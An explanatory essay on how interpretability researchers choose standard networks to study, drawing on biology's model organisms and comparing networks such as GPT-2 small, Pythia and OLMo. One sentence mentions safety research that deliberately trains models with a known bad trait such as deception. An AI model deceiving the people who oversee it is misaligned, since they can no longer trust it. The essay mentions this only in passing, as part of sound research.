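# Choosing model organisms for neural network interpretability

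## What a model organism is, and what it means for a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. The work is slow and there are far too many networks to analyse by hand, so researchers have concentrated on a few: InceptionV1, a network that classifies images; GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI; the Pythia suite, a family of language models in a range of sizes; and some tiny networks made only for study. They often call these networks model organisms, after the species that biologists have concentrated on, such as *E. coli*, fruit flies and mice. A model organism in this sense is a network that many researchers study in depth because they expect what they learn to hold for other networks.

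### The idea in biology

Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) defines the term broadly as non-human species that biologists study extensively to understand a range of biological phenomena, hoping the results will apply to other organisms, especially humans. Biologists used such species before they had the name, which spread in the 1990s with the Human Genome Project. The US National Institutes of Health then made the name official with a list that grew to thirteen species, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, baker's yeast and the plant thale cress.

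Ankeny and Leonelli classify laboratory organisms by their representational scope, which is how many other species biologists expect the results to cover, and their representational target, which is how many kinds of phenomena biologists can study in them. Red-eared terrapins, used to study how turtle shells develop, have a narrow scope and target. Biologists use the fruit fly to study genetics, development, physiology and more, and they routinely extend the results to animals as distant as humans. Ankeny and Leonelli reserve "model organism" for species that are wide in both respects, which form a subset of experimental organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any organism that serves as a model of some target, and grades such organisms from minimal to complex.

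The strict definition would exclude many of the networks that interpretability researchers call model organisms. A small transformer that can only do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) lets researchers study just one phenomenon, so it is closer to the terrapin than to the fly. GPT-2 small fits the definition better because it handles many kinds of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from across the field, lists both among the model organisms in use. It adds that such networks meet only some of the requirements and that researchers have not agreed on which network should be their fruit fly.

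### Three uses of a standard network

A network can stand in for other networks, as GPT-2 small does when someone finds a mechanism in it and then writes about "language models" in general.

A model organism can also be a test-bed for methods. Biologists try out genetic modification and imaging techniques on their standard species, and interpretability researchers do much the same. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which the developers of a tool for tracing behaviour to internal parts tested it on a simple model that implemented a known algorithm. They could check the tool's output against that algorithm, which isn't possible with a network whose workings are unknown.

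A model organism can also give many research groups a shared subject to build on. Biologists have set up standard strains, stock centres that supply them, databases and conferences around the fruit fly and the mouse. Ankeny and Leonelli treat this infrastructure as part of what makes a species a model organism. Neural networks are unusually well suited to shared study because every group that downloads GPT-2 small gets exactly the same weights, whereas breeders can't guarantee identical mice. Sharkey and colleagues expect a shared network to let researchers check new results against old ones and add to one another's experimental tools.

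If a finding turns out to be peculiar to one network, that network has failed as a stand-in for others, but it is still nearly as useful as common ground because other groups can repeat the experiment and argue about it. Its value as a test-bed is harder to judge. Ankeny and Leonelli argue that biologists cannot adopt a technique developed on a model organism without also committing themselves to the view that the organism represents others. Similarly, success on a small network seems to be a reason to trust a tool on a large one only if the two have parts of a similar kind.

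In AI safety, "model organism" also means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known bad trait, such as a tendency to deceive. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses the term this way.

### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model puts a high probability on "Paris". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, uses this example.

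*Weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares them to a compiled computer program, which contains the whole procedure in a form that people cannot simply read. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular input. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in the input changes the activations but not the weights.

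A *neuron* is a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A *layer* is one stage of the calculation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer usually contains a bank of neurons and several attention heads. An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The model needs attention heads because it predicts the next word at the position of "in", but the words that determine the answer come earlier. The *residual stream* is the vector, or list of numbers, at each position, to which every layer adds its output. By the last layer, the vector at "in" must contain the information that makes "Paris" more probable than "Rome".

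A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally; in the example it might be "landmark in Paris". A feature doesn't always have a neuron to itself. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set out the programme of studying networks part by part, describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The essay therefore treats features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest such direction.

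A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Eiffel Tower example, a circuit might include some heads that bring the landmark's name forward to "in" and some neurons that turn it into a city. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a real circuit, tracing GPT-2 small's ability to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 to a small subset of the network. In this circuit, the last banks of neurons raise the probability of years later than the starting year.

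To find out what a part does, researchers interfere with it. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part, for example by setting a head's output to zero. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the head mattered. *Activation patching* is subtler and takes three runs:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations.
2. The researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in", to which it answers "Rome".
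3. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one activation, at one layer and one position, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change. If the answer doesn't change, the information that separates the two prompts lies elsewhere. Researchers repeat the third run across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the technique's other names. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate a limitation of the technique with a pair of prompts about the capitals of France and Italy. Patching between them can show which parts of the network distinguish Paris from Rome, but not which parts encode that the answer is a city, since those have the same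 values in both runs.

Training starts from random weights, and this starting point is called the *seed*. A network trained from another seed may answer "Paris" just as reliably but use a different head. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a network saved partway through training, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers see when an ability appeared.

### The universality hypothesis

Because all living things share an evolutionary history, biologists have a general reason to expect that studying flies will teach them something about humans. Ankeny and Leonelli describe how this shared history justifies treating one species as a sample of a larger group, though they insist that each extrapolation still needs its own evidence. Two networks trained separately from random weights have no common ancestor, so something else must have made them alike if a finding in one is to hold in the other. The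 usual suggestion is that training on similar problems leads to similar solutions.

The universality hypothesis is the third of three claims that Olah and colleagues made about neural networks: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called all three claims speculative, and their evidence for this one anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that two kinds of feature appeared in four image networks of different design: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other. Both are simple features from early layers, and Olah and colleagues left open whether most other features also recur across networks.

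Earlier work had found neurons in different networks whose activity rises and falls together. Olah and colleagues did not think this was enough to show that the networks had learned the same features. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would be highly correlated over a collection of photographs, yet they are different features. To demonstrate the claim properly, researchers would first identify the same feature in several models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbouring features in each.

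Much of research strategy depends on how far universality holds. Olah and colleagues suggest that if it holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and find its entries in one model after another. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society "and hope they stop changing every year". If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over between models and others would have to be relearned each time.

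Olah and colleagues add that studying circuits would still be worthwhile if universality failed. That is right for someone who wants to understand InceptionV1 for its own sake, but the failure would be a much more serious problem for someone who studies it as a stand-in for other networks. Even so, the case for model organisms does not require universality to hold in full. It requires particular findings to hold in the networks researchers apply them to, which they can test one finding at a time.

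### From fifteen parameters to the frontier

The networks in question differ enormously in size. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, illustrate a toy network that compresses five input numbers into two and then tries to rebuild the original five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h$ the compressed version and $x'$ the reconstruction, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix $W$ has ten entries and the vector $b$ has five, so the network has fifteen parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Frontier systems, the most capable of their time, are larger still, but their developers generally do not publish parameter counts.

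Researchers study smaller networks partly because frontier systems, the ones people most want to understand, are hard to work on. Patching requires a researcher to read and overwrite activations, and the companies that build frontier systems usually keep the weights to themselves, so only their own staff can do it. Each patch also normally takes a fresh run of the model, and Sharkey and colleagues note that testing every component of a large network can take a prohibitive amount of compute, although faster approximations exist. Small networks also allow comparisons that would take too much compute at the frontier. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints for each seed, and ran all 576 saved networks on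 a laptop.

Toy models and narrow subtasks in larger models are convenient to study, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that relying on them may lead researchers to favor methods that fail in the realistic settings that matter for safety.

### How two networks can differ

Trott compares the problem to sampling in psychology. A psychologist who tests a few hundred people to learn about people in general has to ask whether they are typical. Interpretability researchers likewise test a handful of networks to learn about language models in general, but nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be.

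Trott writes a single network, or model instance, as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, where $A$ is the architecture, $\theta$ the initial parameters and $D$ the training data. Changing any of the three produces a different instance, and findings from the original may not hold in it.

The smallest change is to $\theta$ alone, as in networks that differ only in their random seed. Training several such networks and looking for the same finding in each shows whether it is specific to one training run.

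Size is part of $A$, but nobody can vary it alone, because a larger network has more parameters and so starts from a different $\theta$. If a researcher finds a circuit in one small model but not in one large model, the difference may be due to size or to chance. Separating the two requires several seeds at each size, which is why Trott's design varies both size and seed.

Other changes of architecture also make comparison difficult, because a part of one network may have no counterpart in the other. InceptionV1, for example, has no attention heads. To compare networks with different architectures, researchers have to ask whether both do the same job, and then how each does it.

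The clean way to test the effect of data is to keep $A$ and $\theta$ fixed and train again on a different $D$. This requires the training code and enough money to run it. Researchers more often compare existing models, which tend to differ in all three at once. GPT-2 small and the Pythia model closest to it in size, for example, have different data, different starting points and somewhat different designs. A circuit that appears in both has therefore passed a fairly hard test, but if it appears in only one, we don't know which difference is responsible.

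Later training fits the notation least well. Developers usually train a language model on a large amount of text, then train it again on examples of good answers or on people's ratings to turn it into an assistant. Trott's $D$ is a single dataset, so it would have to be extended to a sequence of datasets and training goals. However, the test is relatively easy to set up where both versions are available, because the second network starts from the weights of the first and researchers can compare the two part by part.

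They cannot do that with two networks from different seeds. As Trott points out, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fourth head of layer three in one network has no special connection to the fourth head of layer three in another. Trott proposes five standards for treating two circuits as the same. Their parts may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, stand in the same relations to other parts, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. A circuit can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a claim that it transfers is incomplete until the researcher names the standard.

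## What biology's model organisms taught, and where they misled

Biologists have concentrated on a few species for more than a century, a strategy that interpretability researchers have borrowed. The best available evidence about this strategy is biology's record of which results from those species held in others and which did not.

### How three species became standard

*E. coli* became a standard subject partly by luck. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum discovered that its cells can pass genes to one another, which made it usable for genetics. They used K-12, a strain that Stanford University had kept since the 1920s, and Lederberg later estimated that only about one strain in twenty would have worked. Bacteria were also convenient. François Jacob's Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the Bacterial Cell* (1965), lists their fast growth, ability to live on many different media and several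 ways of exchanging genes. Biologists could isolate mutants almost at will and watch the effect of a new gene without the complications of a developing body.

Thomas Hunt Morgan began working with fruit flies at Columbia University in about 1908. The flies can live in milk bottles, eat fruit and produce a new generation in about two weeks. Each mutant that Morgan's group found and mapped helped them locate the next, so the fly became more useful the longer they worked on it. They did not choose it to represent humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early fly researchers studied basic processes and compared the fly with its close relatives, and it became a stand-in for distant species only with the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s.

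Like many other animals, the mouse has the advantage of being a mammal. It is also small and breeds quickly, and hobbyists had already bred varieties with different coats. Clarence Little began inbreeding mice at Harvard in 1909, and in 1929 he founded the Jackson Laboratory, which still supplies standard strains. The guinea pig was used as a model of human epilepsy as early as 1899, but rats and mice later replaced it.

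Researchers chose all three organisms largely for convenience, and kept using them largely because so much had already been invested in them. Breeders removed natural variation from the standard strains so that the same intervention would have the same effect in every laboratory. Stock centres and databases then made it easier to continue with an established species than to start on another. Funding also favoured established species. The encyclopedia cites an internal study by the US National Institutes of Health, reported in 2016, which found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications in general. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles on species other than model organisms fell sharply after 1960 and stood at 25% in 2010, although those articles accounted for 75% of the species diversity in the journal.

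The standard species did not take over all of biology, however. In a survey of 817,239 publications, also cited in the encyclopedia, the share using model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. A standard species seems hardest to replace in fields that have built their tools around it.

### Gene regulation in *E. coli*

*E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes the enzyme that digests lactose only when the sugar is present. Jacob, Jacques Monod and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris showed that the sugar only signals the cell to make the enzyme. In the mid-1950s it had still seemed possible that the sugar moulded the enzyme into shape.

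They had mutants that made the enzyme all the time. Such a mutant might have gained something that turns production on, or lost something that keeps it off. Working with Arthur Pardee, they used bacterial mating to put a normal copy of the control gene and a mutant copy in the same cell. The cell made the enzyme only in response to the sugar, so the normal gene must make a substance that moves through the cell and blocks production. They called this substance the repressor and concluded that the sugar starts production by disabling it.

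The repressor must act on some target, and damage to the target would have the same visible effect as damage to the repressor. Jacob explains how to tell the two apart by describing a house with two doors, each with a radio receiver. Two transmitters send the same signal, which keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, its door opens while the other stays shut.

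Jacob's group ran the equivalent test by building bacteria with two copies of the lactose genes. The mutants fell into the two groups that the analogy predicts. In some, the normal copy restored control, so the fault was in the gene for the repressor. In others, the genes on the same piece of DNA as the fault stayed on even with the normal copy present, so the fault was in the repressor's target, which the group named the operator.

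The operator lies at one end of three neighbouring genes and controls them together. Jacob and Monod called such a unit an operon, and this one is the *lac* operon. If this idea was right, lactose genes that lost their own operator and became attached to another operon should come under that operon's control. The group later isolated bacteria in which a deletion had joined lactose genes to an operon for making purines, which are components of DNA. The usual inducers no longer turned these genes on, and adding purines turned them off.

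Interpretability researchers use methods similar to those of geneticists. Ablation corresponds to disabling a gene by mutation, and activation patching is close to moving a gene into another cell to see what changes.

### What was true of the elephant

"What is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant, only more so." According to *The Semantics and Mechanisms of Enhancers and Promoters* (Struhl, 2026), Monod said this after a lecture in 1954 and apparently never published it. People who quote it often leave out the last three words. The Dutch microbiologist Albert Kluyver had made a similar remark about elephants and butyric acid bacteria in 1926. Monod's remark was a guess, because his work with Jacob on gene regulation was at an early stage and biologists knew almost nothing about how genes were regulated in eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants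 and yeast.

Struhl argues that Monod was right. In both bacteria and eukaryotes, the DNA that controls a gene is separate from the DNA that encodes its protein. The controlling DNA includes promoters, where the machinery that reads the gene attaches, and other sites where proteins attach to raise or lower the gene's activity.

Genes in bacteria and eukaryotes have different default states. Bacterial DNA is generally accessible, so a promoter is enough for a gene to be read unless a repressor prevents it. Eukaryotes pack their DNA around proteins, which blocks the machinery that reads genes, so a gene is essentially off until activator proteins turn it on. Someone who had learned only the *lac* operon would look for repressors of an elephant's gene, when finding its activators is usually more important.

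Bacteria and eukaryotes also differ in how their regulatory proteins find the right sites on DNA. *Different gene regulation strategies revealed by analysis of binding motifs* (2009) compared more than 950 of the short DNA patterns that these proteins recognise. A bacterial protein can find its site from the pattern alone, whereas eukaryotic proteins bind in many places without effect and need several sites close together to be specific. Chemistry World's *Collective interactions dominate gene regulation in eukaryotes* answers Monod's remark with "Up to a point" and calls the principles in complex eukaryotes rather different. Struhl himself published a review in 1999 called *Fundamentally Different Logic of Gene Regulation in Eukaryotes and Prokaryotes* (prokaryotes are bacteria and other organisms without a nucleus). His two positions are compatible because the types of part carried over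 but their arrangement did not, so whether a finding transfers can depend on how much detail it includes.

The *lac* operon did not represent all gene regulation, even within *E. coli*. Jacob and Monod insisted that all gene regulation works through repressors, but Ellis Englesberg and colleagues then found that the *E. coli* genes for using arabinose, another sugar, depend on an activator.

### The fruit fly's Hox genes and *bicoid*

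Hox genes control which structures form where along an animal's body. A fly with a fault in one of them may grow legs where its antennae should be. In the early 1980s biologists found that these genes share a short stretch of DNA, and they used it to find related genes in frogs, mice and humans. Mammals have 39 Hox genes in four clusters. The order of the genes along the chromosome broadly matches the order of the body regions they affect, in both mammals and flies. In 1990 William McGinnis and colleagues put a mouse Hox gene into flies and saw effects much like those of the fly's own gene, including leg structures in place of antennae. The last common ancestor of flies and mice lived more than 500 million years ago.

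The gene *bicoid* acts earlier, in the egg. The mother places its messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, at the front end. The protein made from this RNA spreads through the egg, becoming less concentrated toward the back, and its concentration at each point affects which genes turn on there. If the mother has no working *bicoid*, the embryo develops without a head or thorax. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and colleagues worked this out in the 1980s, and it became the textbook account of how an embryo establishes its front end.

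Biologists who looked for *bicoid* in other insects found it only in the branch of flies that includes the fruit fly. Beetles, honeybees and mosquitoes make heads without it. The gene is an altered copy of a Hox gene, and it took on its role in head formation in an ancestor of that branch.

Both findings came from careful work on flies and concern the layout of the body. A part that is essential in one species can be absent from another that does the same job by different means. A fly embryo cannot make a head without *bicoid*, so that finding might have seemed the more likely of the two to hold in other species. More experiments on flies could not have shown otherwise, because the evidence was in beetles and mosquitoes.

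### Mouse and human inflammation

Biologists disagree about how well the mouse represents humans in severe inflammation, the body's reaction to major injury or infection. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) noted that nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block this reaction in critically ill patients had all failed. They measured how closely the mouse response matches the human one.

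The researchers used blood samples from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. They compared these patients and volunteers with mice that had been injured, burned or given endotoxin, using 16 treated animals and 16 controls for each condition. They kept the 4,918 genes whose activity had changed significantly in the humans and that had a measured counterpart in the mouse.

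The human conditions closely resembled each other. Between injuries and burns, $R^2$ was 0.91 (1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none), and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between any human condition and any mouse model, $R^2$ was at most 0.09, and roughly 47–63% of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gene activity returned to normal within hours or days in the mice but stayed disturbed for months in patients.

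Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. Among these, 77–93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.68. These figures come from the abstract as first published, before a five-page correction in March 2015.

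A small part of the disagreement comes from the choice of units, since an $R^2$ of 0.09 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, which looks closer to 0.43. Most of it comes from the choice of genes. Seok and colleagues asked how much of the human response appears in the mouse, while Takao and Miyakawa asked whether the two species respond alike in the genes that change in both. Agreement among those genes is not trivial, because a gene can change strongly in both species but go up in one and down in the other. But Takao and Miyakawa needed human data to select them. A drug developer who has only mouse data cannot tell which of the genes that changed in mice also change in patients.

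Seok and colleagues also repeated the analysis starting from genes that had changed in the mice, which is closer to the developer's position. The correlations rose only slightly, to at most 0.22. This suggests that the mouse shares part of the human response but is a poor guide to which part. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, from another research group, attributes the dispute to methods of analysis that are not well standardised and so leave room for bias.

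Features of the mouse experiments may also have widened the gap. Mice tolerate endotoxin far better than people do. The lethal dose for most strains is 5–25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram can put a person into shock. The mice also had less extensive burns than most of the patients. They were inbred too, and *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* questions comparing such a uniform strain with a varied group of people. Sixteen mice of one inbred strain have nearly the same genotype, much as sixteen runs of GPT-2 small all test one network. Some biomedical researchers now expose laboratory mice to more microbes to restore some of the variation that standardisation removed.

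### The logic of extrapolation

Biologists' best-known rule for choosing a species comes from the physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that many problems have some animal in which they can be studied most conveniently. Christian Bohr, with whom Krogh worked, studied breathing in the tortoise because its windpipe divides high in the neck, making it easy to study each lung separately. Later physiologists chose the squid because it has a nerve fibre large enough to hold electrodes.

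Biologists who follow Krogh's principle choose a species because it makes one problem easy to study. That doesn't mean the species is typical, and the features that make an animal convenient are often extreme. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, biologists don't usually generalise from species chosen this way as they do from model organisms. The same applies to a network chosen because its workings are easy to read.

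Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie argue that generalising from a model organism depends on evidence that it belongs with the species of interest, such as shared ancestry and mechanisms known to have survived in both lineages. They regard model organisms as samples of a wider class, unlike theoretical models such as sets of equations, where a theorist chooses the contents and states how they correspond to the world. Ankeny and Leonelli object that this leaves out much of how scientists make an organism represent others, through standard strains, shared techniques and long experience. This is a fair description of biology, but biologists had plenty of shared technique and experience with *bicoid*, and their findings still did not generalise to beetles, which lack the gene.

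Extrapolation also faces what the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that the mouse is a good guide to some human mechanism, a biologist must know that the two species are alike in the relevant respects. But a biologist who knew enough about the human mechanism to establish this would no longer need to study it in the mouse.

Steel's solution is to compare the species only at the steps where they are likely to differ. In one of his examples, aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Toxicologists traced the difference to a step in which the mouse liver makes the poison harmless. They could then examine that step in human liver and judge the rat to be the better model for humans, without first working out everything that aflatoxin does in people. The method requires a detailed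 account of the mechanism in the model and at least some access to the target.

### Common descent and its counterpart for networks

Common descent gives biologists a reason to expect similarities between species and helps them predict roughly where those similarities will occur. A trait found in both flies and mice was probably inherited from their common ancestor, so it is likely to occur in that ancestor's many other descendants. The family tree also explains why some findings don't generalize. For example, *bicoid* acquired its role in one branch of the flies and is missing from the branches that had already split off.

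Two networks trained from separate random starts have no common ancestor, though they may share an architecture, a training objective and much of their data. An assistant, however, does descend, almost literally, from the model that its developers trained further.

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) compares the recurrence of features across networks to convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution, as dolphins and bats did with echolocation. In his analogy, training corresponds to evolution and repeatedly produces the same features and circuits. He calls the essay a rough note and warns that he might not stand by it on further thought.

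Olah also points out where the comparison is weak. The familiar examples of convergent evolution are abilities, such as flight, and it isn't surprising when two networks acquire the same ability, but universality is a claim about what is inside them. He suggests that a recurring feature is more like two species independently evolving the same chemical, and that a recurring circuit is perhaps most like the same mutation arising several times.

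Convergence is often limited to function, which matters for mechanistic interpretability because the field largely studies wiring. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopuses they run behind. An anatomist who had studied only human eyes could reasonably predict that octopus eyes have a lens, but would be wrong about how they are wired.

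When two networks share an architecture, objective and training data, a mechanism found in one is worth looking for in the other, especially if the task has few good solutions. The second network may still lack it, because training may have found another mechanism that works as well. These similarities also give little reason to expect the same mechanism in a frontier system with a different architecture or further stages of training. Olah reports that every vision network he had studied contained high-low frequency detectors, but some of the largest seemed to split the function across several more specialised detectors.

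Networks do have large advantages over species. Olah notes that interpretability researchers have access to all the weights, which neuroscientists lack for brains. Researchers can also retrain a network from a new seed, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the fly. With open-weight models, researchers can therefore escape the extrapolator's circle fairly easily by working out a mechanism in a small model and testing its doubtful steps in a larger one. With closed frontier systems, outside researchers can observe only behavior, which may reveal little about the wiring, as the octopus and human eye illustrate.

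## What researchers ask of a model organism, and how the usual choices compare

Even without the closed systems, researchers have many networks to choose from. Sharkey and colleagues want a standard network to be open, cheap to work with and representative of other networks. Other groups should be able to repeat its training, which requires open training data, and it should exist in several versions trained from different seeds.

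The list goes back to *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a post by Lee Sharkey, Sid Black and Beren Millidge for the AI company Conjecture. It summarises discussions among researchers at Conjecture, Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. At that time, the field had a standard image classifier, InceptionV1, but had not agreed on a transformer. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field still has no agreed model organism.

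### The criteria

The Conjecture team wanted several standard networks of different sizes, because many researchers cannot run a very large model, but large models can learn more interesting internal structure than small ones. The networks also had to be open, so that independent researchers and people at different organisations could study the same ones.

The team asked for several seeds so that researchers could make statistical claims, such as how common a circuit is. It thought training costs might restrict this to smaller models.

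Researchers who study how a network learns need many checkpoints and a record of the data used at each training step. With both, they can repeat the training exactly.

The last item on the list is a tradeoff between ease of interpretation and typicality. SoLU networks use a different activation function, which seems to make them easier to interpret. But most networks in commercial use are not SoLU networks, so a researcher who chose one as a standard model organism might learn things that don't hold for other networks.

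Biologists' criteria are more numerous. Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues (2020), in *How to choose your research organism*, started from more than 160 articles that cite Krogh's principle and added interviews and observations from their own fieldwork. They argue that "convenience", the usual explanation, lumps together too many different reasons. They separate out twenty criteria in five groups:

- access, which includes ease of supply and ethics
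- tractability, which includes standardisation and available techniques
- resourcing, which includes previous use and training requirements
- economies, which include money and community support
- promise, which includes novelty and how far results might extend to other species.

Several of these criteria match what interpretability researchers ask for. Ease of supply corresponds to open weights, and the potential for comparison with other species corresponds to representativeness. But the interpretability list lacks a basic criterion that Dietrich and colleagues include, "phenomenal access", which means that the organism must give access to the phenomenon in question. For example, a network that never learned to refuse is useless for studying refusal, even if it is open, cheap and available in ten seeds.

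The two lists also treat variation differently. Biologists ask for standardisation, whereas interpretability researchers already have identical copies and ask for extra seeds.

### Studying the same individual

Each experiment on a standard mouse strain uses different mice, and often kills them. Interpretability researchers can all study the same trained network. They can remove a neuron, see what changes, put the neuron back and remove another, and others can repeat the experiment on an identical copy.

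In 2020, OpenAI built a website called Microscope around this advantage. It showed pictures of what every neuron in the significant layers of eight or nine vision networks responds to (the announcement gives both numbers), and OpenAI called these networks "model organisms". In the announcement's example, a researcher suspects that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector, which the network builds from a wheel detector and a window detector, neurons 373 and 237 in layer 4b. Anyone who doubted this could look up all three neurons within seconds, because each had its own web address.

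If two groups use the same network with the same weights and disagree about neuron 447, the network can't be the reason, so they can look for the cause in their images, code or interpretation. A geneticist who fails to reproduce a result in mice also has to consider whether the mice were different. Groups that study the same network can also share preparatory work. Producing visualisations of the neurons in a whole network can take hundreds of hours of computing on specialised chips, and OpenAI has already done this and made the results available to everyone.

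A network's name does not always show which version a researcher studied. OpenAI mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation and links to exact neurons partly to avoid confusion between them.

### The usual choices

Google researchers built InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI later used it for much of the early work on circuits.

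GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a researcher can ablate all 144 heads one at a time on modest equipment. OpenAI trained it to continue text from web pages but did not release that text or any intermediate checkpoints.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023 for research on how language models learn. The models range from millions to billions of parameters. EleutherAI trained them on data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. A later project retrained the smaller models from nine more random seeds. None of the models was trained further to act as an assistant.

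The Allen Institute for AI makes OLMo and publishes its weights, data, code and checkpoints, including those from the later stages of training that turn the model into an assistant. OLMo is therefore fully open and resembles commercial models, but there is generally only one full training run at each size.

Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are much closer to commercial products, but the companies don't release the training data or the intermediate checkpoints. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list.

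The table lists Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 because researchers have had time to build tools for them. There are newer models, such as Qwen 3.5, which was released on 15 February 2026 according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). TransformerLens, which appears several times, is a software library for reading and overwriting a model's activations. The last column is a rough judgement.

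| Network | Parameters | Year | Weights | Training data | Checkpoints | Seeds | Ready-made tools | Resemblance to current systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 7 million | 2014 | Open | Available to researchers | Final only | One standard network, in several versions | Microscope | Very low: images only, no attention heads |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 2019 | Open | Withheld | Final only | One | TransformerLens, sparse autoencoders | Low: an early transformer with no assistant training |
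| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 2023 | Open | Published | 154 per model | Ten up to 410 million parameters, otherwise one | TransformerLens, sparse autoencoders | Low: no assistant training |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | 1 to 32 billion | 2024–25 | Open | Published | Many, including later stages | Generally one | OLMoTrace, which matches outputs to training text | Fairly high |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 2025 | Open, under Google's terms | Withheld | Before and after assistant training | One | TransformerLens, Gemma Scope 2 | Fairly high, but not a reasoning model |
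| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2024 | Open, under Meta's terms | Withheld | Final only | One | TransformerLens, a sparse autoencoder | Fairly high, but not a reasoning model |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 235 billion | 2025 | Open | Withheld | Before and after assistant training, for most sizes | One | TransformerLens | High: works with or without reasoning |

### Conflicts between the criteria

No network in the table does well in every column. Pythia has the most seeds but little resemblance to a current assistant, while Qwen3 resembles one much more closely but has far fewer seeds.

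The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that certain virtues of a theoretical model, such as generality and realism, necessarily conflict. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that choosing an organism involves fixed trade-offs like these. In their account, biologists weigh many criteria at once, and which ones conflict depends on the research situation.

This seems true of networks too, because most of the conflicts have practical causes. Large models are trained from one seed because training is expensive, but an organisation with enough money could train them from ten. Models that resemble commercial products usually come without their training data because companies withhold it, though OLMo's developer released its data. The conflict between ease of interpretation and typicality may be harder to remove, since whatever makes a network easier to interpret may also make it less typical.

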